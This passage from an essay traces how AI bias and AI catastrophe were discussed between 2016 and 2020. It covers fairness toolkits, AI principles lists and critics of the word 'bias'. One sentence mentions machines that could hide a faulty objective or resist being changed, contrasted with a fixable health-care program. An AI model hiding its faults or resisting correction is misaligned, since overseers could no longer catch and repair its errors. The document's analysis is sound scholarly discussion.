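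| What-If Tool (Google) | A trained program and sample data | Error rates by group, the effect of changing one fact about a person, and cut-off scores to suit a chosen definition of fairness |

Reweighing, one of IBM's nine methods, changes how much each record counts in the data a program learns from. For example, an employer might hire 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female ones. If sex had made no difference, the employer would have hired 40 of each. Reweighing therefore counts each hired woman as 40/30, or about 1.33 people, and each hired man as 40/50, or 0.8. It adjusts the rejected applicants in the same way, so hiring rates are equal in the weighted records. The adjustments are the same whether or not the employer was unfair. In IBM's tests on US census data, reweighing narrowed the gap between races with little loss of accuracy.

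The tools also rely on the user to supply the correct answers. If a user had entered the hospital's scores and given cost as the correct answer, any of the tools could have confirmed that the scores matched the costs equally well for both races. A comparison of selection rates would have seemed to favour Black patients, who were 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those the program selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they compared the scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which the program was not built to predict.

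Wexler and colleagues described a student project with a similar limit. A group at MIT trained a program to imitate Boston police officers' decisions to search people they had stopped, using more than 150,000 records of stops. With the What-If Tool, the students found that the strongest influence on the prediction was which officer had made the stop, ahead of race, age and sex. This finding was useful and unexpected, but the records covered only people the police had stopped, so the tool could not show whether the stops themselves were fair.

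Google's team had hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool, but found that hardly anyone outside the field had a trained model and a dataset to load into it. Facebook's tool worked only on some common types of model, and experts told VentureBeat that the tool was insufficient.

The toolmakers mostly admitted such limits. Bellamy and colleagues wrote that their measures "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness". Google (2019) released another set of tools that December and cautioned that good results for every group do not prove a system fair. Measurement still became routine. By the spring of 2019, according to Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019), many of the company's product teams were testing image software by skin tone, age and gender, and voice software by dialect as well.

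### What companies could act on

By the end of 2019 a company could treat bias much as it treated any other product defect. In the strongest cases, the harm fell on an identifiable group, a researcher had measured the gap, and a single firm made the product and had something it could change. Gender Shades and the health-care study had all of these features, and in both cases companies began repairs within months. Amazon's hiring tool lacked a public measurement of the gap. COMPAS had an identifiable group, a measured gap and a single maker, but no repair that both sides accepted, and Broward County kept using it as before. These four cases suggest, but do not prove, that whether a repair was available mattered at least as much as the size of the harm.

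Surveillance did not fit this pattern well. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that police face recognition networks already covered at least 117 million Americans. A program that recognised everyone equally well would close the gap in error rates, but it would also make everyone easier to track. IBM's attempt to reduce bias added to the problem, because it built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photos whose owners had never agreed to their use in training face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, but their study did not address either.

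Harms to workers were also hard to express as a gap between groups. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes another toolkit, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and covers two kinds of harm, in which a system gives a group fewer opportunities or works less well for it. Warehouse software that set an exhausting pace for everyone would cause neither kind. Andrew Ng had worried about truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving trucks. Those drivers were easy to identify and count, but no adjustment to the trucks would restore their jobs.

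A toolkit that starts from a trained program is used too late to help decide whether anyone should build that program. Critics of technical fixes emphasized this question, and they also emphasized surveillance. Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool, but Dastin reported that it had since formed a new team to try again, this time with a focus on diversity.

VentureBeat reported a claim by the journalist Karen Hao that work on bias helped Facebook avoid regulation that might slow its growth, while its leaders repeatedly weakened efforts against misinformation. If Hao was right, attention to bias was crowding out attention to misinformation, another present harm, and fear of extinction was not the cause.

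Loss of control over AI lacked the features that made bias manageable. It would harm everyone, and a fairness metric that subtracts one group's rate of harm from another's gives zero when all groups are harmed equally. The dangerous system did not exist, so no company was responsible for it, and how to fix it was still a research problem.

Even so, the health-care program had the kind of fault that worried researchers who studied how to control AI. Like the vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research agenda, it pursued exactly the target people had set, which was not what they wanted. Optum could fix the program by choosing a better target because outsiders had noticed the fault and the program, unlike the machines Bostrom warned about, could not hide it or resist the change.

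## 2017 to 2019: what AI principles promised about bias and about catastrophe

While engineers fixed individual products, their employers published lists of AI principles, as did governments, universities and campaign groups. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard lawyer who surveyed the lists, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that new ones were coming out "hot and heavy" when her team began.

A list of AI principles has no page limit, so its wording gives a fair idea of which dangers its writers thought of, or at least which ones they wanted to be seen taking seriously.

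### Asilomar, January 2017

One of the earliest well-known lists of AI principles came from people who worried about superintelligence. Before its conference at Asilomar in California, the Future of Life Institute collected proposals from earlier reports and asked invitees to comment on them. Small groups then rewrote the proposals at the meeting. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list.

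The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with "longer-term issues". Under these principles, people must plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact and keep strict control over systems that improve or copy themselves. Anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for all of humanity, not for one state or organisation.

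The word "bias" does not appear in the Asilomar list, and "fair" appears only once, in a question about how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient". ProPublica had published its COMPAS investigation only eight months earlier. The principle closest to that investigation is number 8, which says that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. GeekWire took this as an answer to the controversy over sentencing software. The rule would have required Northpointe, which kept its formula secret, to disclose more. But if an auditor had then found the unequal error rates that ProPublica had counted, the list had no principle for deciding whether they were acceptable.

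Not everyone who supported a principle shared the worry behind it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, an idea he called "a distraction". He was more worried about job losses and about terrorists who might program an AI to kill, and he did not mention discrimination. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville did not mention it either, and defended the same principle by comparing it with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default.

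### Company and government lists

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. Fortune (2016) quoted their promise to recommend best practices on "ethics, fairness and inclusivity", among other subjects. But the Partnership's eight *Tenets* that followed do not contain the words "bias" or "fair", and do not refer to general AI or loss of control. In them, the members promised to benefit "as many people as possible", protect privacy and keep AI "within secure constraints".

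In *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, published in January 2017, IBM promised to disclose when it used AI and where the data came from. The document did not mention bias, and it mentioned control mainly to reassure people that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" and "will and should remain within human control". In the 2018 version, IBM kept the promises about disclosure almost word for word but dropped the sentences about independent agency and human control. It also added a sentence on bias, writing that bias "can never be fully eliminated" but that every company advancing AI had "an obligation to address it proactively".

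Of the company texts here, IBM's revision comes closest to showing that concern about bias displaced concern about catastrophe, but it is weak evidence. IBM had dismissed the danger of catastrophe in 2017, so there was little concern to displace. The revision's new sentence on bias was not a firm promise, though IBM released its free fairness toolkit in the same year as the revision.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, included guarding against bias in a set of rules for AI that he published in June 2016, three months after the Tay scandal. Microsoft's short book *The Future Computed* (2018) put fairness first among six principles and spent more than three pages on it. One example was a program that learns from employment records that most software developers are male, and so favours men. Later that year, Reuters reported a real case of this kind at Amazon.

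The book defines fairness as AI making the same recommendation for people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications. Its loan example stretches the idea further. Suppose that software correctly gives each of 100 applicants a 70 per cent chance of defaulting, so 70 would default and 30 would repay. Microsoft called the system unfair "in application" if loan officers read the score as "bad credit risk" and refuse all 100. Many banks would call that prudent. The refusal is probably not bias under Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, because it rests on a reasonable ground. Microsoft's remedy was to train the loan officers to understand the score.

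The book's chapter on principles begins with four questions, including "How do we not lose control of our machines" alongside ones about fairness, safety and privacy. Microsoft never answered the question about control directly. The section on reliability comes closest, with advice to test systems in unexpected conditions and to plan how a machine should hand over to a person in critical situations. Elsewhere the company wrote that there was "a long way to go" before computers had general intelligence. It treated loss of control as an ordinary engineering problem, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done, but in much less detail.

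OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018 with the opposite emphasis. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses the abbreviation 12 times in about a page and never uses "bias" or "fair". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

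This was an unusual public promise for a laboratory. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". On present systems, it wrote only that AI would have a "broad societal impact before AGI" and that it wanted to lead in the areas that suited its mission.

Governments followed on 22 May 2019, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, released its AI principles (TechNode, 2019). These listed fairness and non-discrimination among the values developers should respect, and bias among the risks to manage, together with privacy, security and safety. They did not discuss general AI. Three days later BAAI, a state-backed Chinese research institute, released its *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Under these, developers should make systems as fair as possible, "reducing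 possible discrimination and biases". The principles also encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. In June a Chinese government expert group went further on bias. According to DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, the group called on developers to "eliminate bias and discrimination", although IBM had said nobody could fully do this.

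The table includes Google's list, whose origins were different from the others'.

| List | "Bias" or "fair" | Loss of control, general AI or extreme risk | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Neither | Not mentioned | Members "endeavor to uphold" the tenets |
| IBM, January 2017 | Neither | Dismisses independent agency; AI "will and should" stay within human control | Statement of company policy |
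| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar, 2017 | "Fair" once, about legal systems | Five of 23 principles | "Must" for the gravest risks, but no one in particular has the duty |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Both, at length | One question about losing control; general AI is a long way off | "Should" |
| IBM, 2018 | Bias in AI; "fair" only about government data policies | Not mentioned | "Obligation to address" bias |
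| OpenAI, April 2018 | Neither | The main subject | "Commit", including a pledge to stop competing |
| Google, June 2018 | Both | Human "direction and control"; no general AI | "Seek to avoid" unjust impacts; "will not" build weapons |
| OECD, May 2019 | Both | Safety in general; no general AI | A recommendation to governments, not legally binding |
| BAAI, Beijing, May 2019 | Both | Risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research "should be encouraged" |

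Every list in the table from 2018 onwards, except OpenAI's, mentions bias in AI systems. None of the three earlier lists does. Only the Beijing list makes recommendations about both bias and superintelligence.

### Project Maven and Google's bias clause

Google wrote its AI principles after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US military under which the company's software analysed images from drone footage. In April 2018 the New York Times reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that some staff resigned. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, Google did not renew the contract and drew up its principles in response to the outcry. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published them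 on 7 June 2018 and called them "concrete standards".

The employees had objected to weapons, not to bias or extinction, and the list's firmest language is about weapons. Google wrote that it "will not design or deploy" AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates human rights. It kept the right to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

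Bias comes second among the seven "objectives" in Google's AI principles, under the heading "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". Google promised that it "will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people" and listed race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief as characteristics that needed particular care. American federal law on job discrimination does not protect income or political belief.

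Google's clause on bias commits the company to very little. Google promised to try, but did not name a measure, a threshold or anyone who would check. It wrote "unfair bias" rather than "bias", and admitted that telling fair biases from unfair ones "is not always simple" and differs between cultures. The qualification makes sense because statisticians use "bias" without any moral meaning, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is what counts as unfair. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe could have claimed to meet the clause because its scores had nearly equal predictive values for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica could have accused it of breaking the clause because the error rates were unequal.

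Google's principles made safety a separate objective from bias, although the company's head of AI had called biased data "the real safety question" eight months earlier. Google promised to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm", which is close to the definition of accidents in *Concrete Problems*, and to follow "best practices in AI safety research". It did not mention general AI, even though its sister company DeepMind had been founded to build it.

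Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) restated the objectives and described two projects the company had reviewed under them. Google selected and reported these reviews itself, so they do not amount to an audit, but few other organizations that published AI principles offered as much.

### What the surveys could count

By late 2018 there were enough lists of AI principles for researchers to compare. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 lists, with 13 from universities, non-profits and other associations, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They chose keywords for ten topics. "Bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice" counted towards fairness, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" belonged to a separate topic. They then added related words to each set, such as "unfair" for "fairness", using a program that represents words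 with similar meanings as nearby vectors. They counted a list as covering a topic if any of the topic's keywords appeared in it even once.

Only one list of AI principles covered all ten topics, and most did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues recommended that future lists include long-term planning for both, and complained that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously. Companies mentioned collaboration more often than other authors did, but privacy and security less often.

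Counting words has limits, some of which the researchers pointed out. "Race" can refer to ethnicity or to an arms race. A single passing use of a word counts as coverage, and so might a dismissal. The AGI keywords would have missed Asilomar's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks" if its principles had not also mentioned "superintelligence", and "human control" counted towards safety. The method could therefore undercount worry about catastrophe in a broad sense. Its main finding still agrees with the texts in the table, only three of which call for planning for general AI or superintelligence.

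The better-known surveys of AI principles did not list catastrophe as a topic. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena studied 84 documents and sorted their contents into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them. In 2020, Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80 per cent of them. The same year, Fjeld and her colleagues identified eight themes in 36 documents. Fairness and non-discrimination was the only theme present in all 36.

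These results helped to establish fairness as a principle everyone agreed on, and Fjeld spoke of "a convergence around general themes". The agreement is partly a result of how broad the categories were. Her team's 36 documents included the Asilomar principles and the Partnership on AI's tenets, which contain no promise about biased AI. They could still qualify because the fairness theme also covered inclusiveness, such as a promise to benefit as many people as possible.

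Jobin's and Fjeld's surveys show how often AI principles promised fairness, but not how often they warned of catastrophe. In Jobin's scheme, a warning about extinction would fall under "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, together with ordinary calls for safety and security. That category appeared in 60 of the 84 documents, but the total does not show how many of the 60 warned of anything worse than a faulty product. In Fjeld's scheme, the nearest themes were "safety and security" and "human control of technology", which included a person's right to have a human review an automated decision.

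Yi Zeng, who led the keyword study, was the lead drafter of the Beijing principles five months later. This may explain why they are the only list in the table to cover both bias and catastrophe. Their passage on long-term planning closely follows his own recommendation.

### The argument in Brussels

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to write ethics guidelines for AI. Their December 2018 draft had a section on critical concerns, including identifying people without their consent, scoring citizens and autonomous weapons. The section ended with potential longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group said the section had been highly controversial among its members.

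The final guidelines of April 2019 kept one short paragraph on long-term concerns, which advised people to keep them under review because there might be "unknown unknowns". The group moved its examples to a footnote, where it wrote that some people in the debate considered general AI and superintelligence long-term concerns and that many others thought them unrealistic. Fairness, by contrast, was one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the group wrote questions that developers could use to check for unfair bias.

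One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the negotiations in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month. He wrote that he and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by governments, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. The chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Other members, many of them from industry, then insisted on removing the words "red lines".

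In Metzinger's account, loss of control and citizen scoring both lost their place as red lines, so his account does not describe a simple contest between bias and catastrophe. Citizen scoring was the kind of harm that critics of the extinction debate wanted people to notice. The remedy for both was a ban, while fairness survived as a requirement that a company could meet by improving its product. This is only Metzinger's version of events, and he had lost the argument, but he still called the guidelines the best basis for further discussion available anywhere in the world.

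### Principles as a shield against law

Metzinger called the result "ethics washing". Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made the most detailed version of this charge in *The Intercept* in December 2019. He argued that Silicon Valley had promoted the discussion of "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. He wrote that the industry tended to support having only voluntary principles, or moderate laws that require technical adjustments without seriously threatening profits, and to oppose strict laws that curb or ban a technology.

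If that is right, it helps to explain why companies took up the issue of bias so readily. The repairs that Microsoft and IBM made after Gender Shades were technical adjustments, whereas a ban on police use of face recognition would cost them sales however accurate their programs were. But the argument has no particular connection with extinction, since companies could use fairness to avoid a ban on surveillance without thinking about superintelligence.

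Others have made a similar charge against people who warn of catastrophe. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compared the 2017 Asilomar meeting with the 1975 meeting there, where biologists agreed safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, who organised the earlier meeting, thought it succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Critics of the 1975 meeting replied that the experts had also decided which questions the public could ask, and some of the scientists involved valued it for keeping strict regulation away. Blue and Hogan argued that the Future of Life Institute repeated this in 2017 with an invitation-only meeting that put the far future on the agenda and left industry in charge.

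The critics have a point about who took part. Their case on regulation is weaker, because the Future of Life Institute did not settle for voluntary promises. Its open letter of March 2023, which cited the Asilomar principles, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a demand that was inconvenient for the companies that built them.

There are several replies to the general charge. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", meaning dismissing moral reasoning altogether because companies misuse it. Principles can also help bring about laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to the expert group's guidelines and bans certain kinds of social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger failed to keep in those guidelines. In its 2018 book, Microsoft did not claim that principles could replace law. It insisted that existing laws on fairness,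 privacy and injury applied to AI with "no exceptions", and it expected governments to consider new ones.

A published promise also gives outsiders something to hold a company to, though the company can still change its mind. Google's case provides some evidence of both.

### The lists today

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with new ones under three headings, "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative partnership" (Google, 2025). The new version dropped the promises not to build weapons or certain surveillance systems, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. It replaced them with a general aim to align with users' goals, social responsibility and accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants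 In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this "almost meaningless". Because the 2018 principles had used the words "will not", critics could show exactly what Google had taken back.

Google cut its bias clause to a few words, a promise of testing and safeguards to "avoid unfair bias", and the change drew little attention. Google gave up almost nothing, because the old clause had committed it to very little.

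Microsoft has kept all six of its principles, with fairness still first. In September 2026, its *Principles and approach* asked how an AI system might allocate opportunities, resources and information fairly. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* adds the aim of reducing stereotypes. Stereotyping is a more typical problem for programs that generate text and images than for the loan software in the 2018 book.

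IBM's old sentence about bias was still online, unchanged, in May 2026. On a newer page, under the heading "Fairness and Human Value Alignment", IBM asks that systems avoid hateful content and harmful actions. The word "bias" does not appear there. "Value alignment" was the title of a 2017 Asilomar principle for highly autonomous machines, and IBM now uses almost the same phrase for products it sells to businesses.

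OpenAI's Charter was also still on its website in June 2026. That April, the company's chief executive had published a companion to it, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which promises to prevent "catastrophic harm" and gives new pathogens and attacks on computer systems as examples of the risks. The detailed commitments on such risks are in separate safety frameworks. Altman did not repeat the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safer rival, but wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further. He did not discuss biased or unfair AI, though Zeng's keyword method might well have counted the document as covering fairness because it concedes that it is "very fair to critique us".

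## 2017 to 2020: critics who found the word "bias" too narrow

While companies were adding promises about bias to their AI principles, some of the people who had done most to publicise biased software were becoming dissatisfied with the word. They wanted institutions to deal with present harms and had little interest in superintelligence, but they thought "bias" covered too few of those harms and made them sound like faults for engineers to fix.

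### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

In December 2017, Kate Crawford gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California. Wired described the talk as an "ethical wake-up call". According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford divided the damage that biased systems do into two kinds.

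A *harm of allocation* occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource. Kate Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A *harm of representation* occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, even if nobody loses a loan or a job. Google Photos did this when it labeled Black people "gorillas", and so does software that classifies smiling East Asian people as blinking.

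According to the publisher Packt's summary of the lecture, harms of representation had received less attention because they are harder to track or express in a formula. A refused mortgage, which is a harm of allocation, is a single decision at a known moment and easy to count, while a demeaning picture of a group changes attitudes slowly. Institutions therefore recognize harms of allocation much more easily, although Crawford thought that harms of representation lay at their root.

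Crawford illustrated the connection with the 2013 study of search advertisements that she and Ryan Calo had cited in *Nature*. An employer who looks up a Black applicant's name and sees an advertisement for criminal-records checks may turn the applicant down. The study counted advertisements and did not test whether they affected hiring, though such an effect is plausible. Crawford insisted that the link between Black names and crime was harmful even outside hiring.

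She also doubted the usual fix, which was to adjust the results. Google's image search once showed almost only men for "CEO", and Google adjusted it. Crawford asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work" in such corrections. Suppose one chief executive in ten is a woman. A page of ten pictures could show one woman, to match the facts, or five, to avoid teaching children that the job is for men. People can use a fairness metric to check the results against either target, but not to decide which target to use.

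### Bias as a diversion

Five months later Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell Tech and New York University's law school, gave a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York about "seductive diversions" in discussions of AI. Two of them were AI bias and superintelligence. She complained that people who discussed superintelligence did not have to be proved right or wrong in their lifetimes, and that they seldom mentioned the companies involved.

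Powles's main example was *Gender Shades*. She called the usual remedy perverse, because programs that recognised Black women better would also make it easier to watch people who already faced discrimination. She thought the narrow computational idea of "bias" kept people from asking whether a social problem needed software at all. She wanted more discussion of monopolies, data hoarded by a few companies, computing's energy use, and a regulator that would approve systems before large-scale use, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

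That December she and Helen Nissenbaum argued in an essay, "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence", that bias is a social problem that automation cannot solve, that even a successful fix can do harm, and that trying to fix bias draws attention away from whether anyone should build the system. Nissenbaum had co-written the 1996 paper that gave computing its best-known definition of bias.

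Powles argued that work on bias was a distraction, as Crawford had argued about talk of extinction in her 2016 article. Powles's evidence was also anecdotal. She observed that a whole day of talks about AI had passed without a mention of the big technology companies.

Her argument is strong for face recognition but weaker for the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because extra care for the sickest patients is worth providing and predicting a better target made the program fairer. Measuring bias also sometimes helped the case for refusal. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to them until there was a federal law regulating it. Opponents of face recognition had often cited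 its unequal error rates, though the protests over the police killing of George Floyd were the more immediate cause of the companies' decisions.

### Fairness as a property of software

Andrew Selbst, who had warned with Solon Barocas about biased hiring software in 2015, made a related objection from inside the field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, wrote that fairness and justice are "properties of social and legal systems like employment and criminal justice", so it is a mistake to look for them in the software alone. They described five traps:

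- *Framing*: designers leave out the people who act on the software's advice. Suppose that a program recommends jailing 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge always follows it for one group but releases half of those it flags in the other, the court jails 20 people from the first and 10 from the second.
- *Portability*: designers reuse a tool where its assumptions fail. Selbst and colleagues compared this with French generators that failed in West Africa because their engineers had not considered how villagers would share them and pay for power.
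- *Formalism*: designers treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. If an employer fires someone because of race, that is illegal, while firing the same person for poor work is legal. The outcome is identical, so a metric that looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two apart.
- *Ripple effect*: the software changes the institution that adopts it. Courts punish people for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a risk score may encourage judges to concentrate on the danger of another crime, because that is what it measures.
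- *Solutionism*: designers who start from the technology never consider doing without it.

The formalism trap applies to the fairness toolkits. Several researchers had used the American 80 per cent guideline on hiring rates to define disparate impact, but in law a low ratio only raises the question of whether the employer's test is justified.

Selbst and colleagues wanted to keep the mathematics and called most individual papers in the field excellent. They advised designers to include at least one social element, such as a court or a manager, in whatever they test for fairness, but conceded that including everything would destroy the advantages of abstraction. Their advice is harder to follow than the instructions in a toolkit, because a company can test its own program before selling it but can hardly test every judge who will use it.

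### What programs learn from language

Many programs that handle language represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words appear near it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in April 2017, adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to these vectors. In the original test, people sort words on a screen and respond faster when they must pair ideas they already associate, such as flowers and pleasantness.

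A program has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues measured how close its vectors were. Take two sets of target words, X (say, programmer, engineer, scientist) and Y (nurse, teacher, librarian), and two sets of attribute words, A (man, male) and B (woman, female). Each target word w gets a score

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

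where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female ones, its score is +0.2. The test compares the average score of X with that of Y, and then reshuffles the target words to see how often chance would produce so large a gap. Six words can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. If only the real division gives a gap that large, the odds of getting it by chance are 1 in 20.

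Caliskan and colleagues used word vectors that Stanford researchers had built from 840 billion words of web text. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* reports that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were. Female names were closer to words such as "wedding", and male names to words such as "salary". African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were.

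"Bias" in this paper covers all these associations, including the harmless one about insects. Caliskan and colleagues noted that some were accurate, since 77 per cent of American programmers were men. An accurate association can still cause trouble when a program uses it to make a guess. Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and "he or she is a nurse" into "she is a nurse".

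The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explained the difficulty in statistical terms. A measurement can be biased only in relation to what it is used to measure. Word vectors are a good measure of how people have written English, but a bad measure of how professional a job applicant is. A hiring program that scored résumés by their closeness to career words might give women lower scores because of their names.

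In 2016 other researchers had proposed to "debias" the vectors. They found the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and removed it from words that should have no gender. But Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, warned that a prejudice in one application might be the meaning someone wants in another. A historian counting male and female characters in old novels, for example, needs the gender information that debiasing removes.

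### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language processing, and kept the word in quotation marks throughout. They excluded papers that used it in other senses, such as inductive bias. They sorted each paper twice, by the reason it gave for the work and by what its method actually measured or tried to reduce. A paper could count in several rows of the table, which leaves out 20 general surveys.

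| Subject | Papers that gave it as a reason | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harms of representation | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with the language of particular groups | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Many researchers justified their work by pointing to harms such as unfair hiring, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce harms of that kind. Typically, researchers measured stereotypes in word vectors and speculated that these would some day affect a program that reads résumés. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for the work and often dealt only with how well the system performed.

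Researchers also used the same phrase, "racial bias", for quite different problems. They applied it to word vectors that placed African American names near unpleasant words, and to programs that rated tweets as more offensive if they contained features of African American English. The first problem is how text describes Black people and the second is how software treats Black writers, so a fix for one may not help with the other. Part of the second problem may come from the people who label the training examples. In an experiment that Blodgett and colleagues cite, labellers were less likely to call such tweets offensive if researchers had prompted them to think about dialect.

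The survey recommended that researchers draw on what linguists and sociologists know about language and social hierarchy, and treat harms of representation as harmful in their own right. It also recommended that they state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Finally, it recommended that they work with the communities the systems affect, and question who holds power over the technology.

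A finding of bias can be useful even without an explanation of the harm. For example, a translator that assumes doctors are men is obviously flawed. The explanation matters more when engineers choose a fix, because they can't tell whether they have reduced the harm until they have decided what it is. In July 2020, the sociologist Zajko also complained in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that discussions of AI bias covered much the same ground as research on inequality, which had more specific terms.

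### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), published in the same month as the survey, described OpenAI's GPT-3, a program that writes by predicting the next word. The researchers gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely it was to continue with a male or a female word. For 83 per cent of the 388 occupations tested, a male word was more likely.

They also averaged the logarithm of the female-to-male odds over all the occupations, getting −1.11 for the plain sentence, −2.14 for "The competent detective was a" and −1.15 for "incompetent". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones in the plain sentence and after "incompetent", and eight and a half times as likely after "competent". Male words may be more common in general, which could explain part of the first figure but not easily why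 calling the worker competent nearly tripled the odds of a male word.

Other tests gave similar results. "Terrorism" and "violent" were among the 40 words that GPT-3 most favoured when writing about Islam rather than other religions. In five of the seven model sizes, the words that appeared with "Black" had a lower average sentiment than those for any other racial group. The researchers cautioned that they had prompted the program to write about race, and that a passage about slavery would count as negative whatever attitude it took.

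"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, cited Crawford's lecture on the harms of bias. Its closing advice, which closely followed Blodgett and colleagues, called for clearer statements about harm and attention to the communities affected, and warned against trying to "remove" bias with metrics alone. The paper had several pages on bias, along with sections on deliberate misuse and energy use, but no section on loss of control. OpenAI's 2018 Charter did not use the word "bias". The two documents had different purposes, so the difference is weak evidence of a change in the company's priorities.

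GPT-3 also made "bias" harder to define because it has many uses, such as writing advertisements, stories and computer code. A risk score for defendants has one use, so critics can compare its errors across groups. Participants in a workshop on GPT-3, reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), pointed out that researchers usually analyse bias in a particular use, so bias is hard to correct through the training data of a general-purpose system. One participant thought that all datasets are biased in some way, and that the task was to decide which biases were harmful by moral or legal standards.

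### Whether the bias is in the data

In June 2020 people tried out PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp face. It turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man and one of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into a white woman, according to *Power, Harms, and Data* (Loukides 2020). Yann LeCun of Facebook wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (quoted on the website AI Myths). He explained that the program had learned from a collection of mostly white faces.

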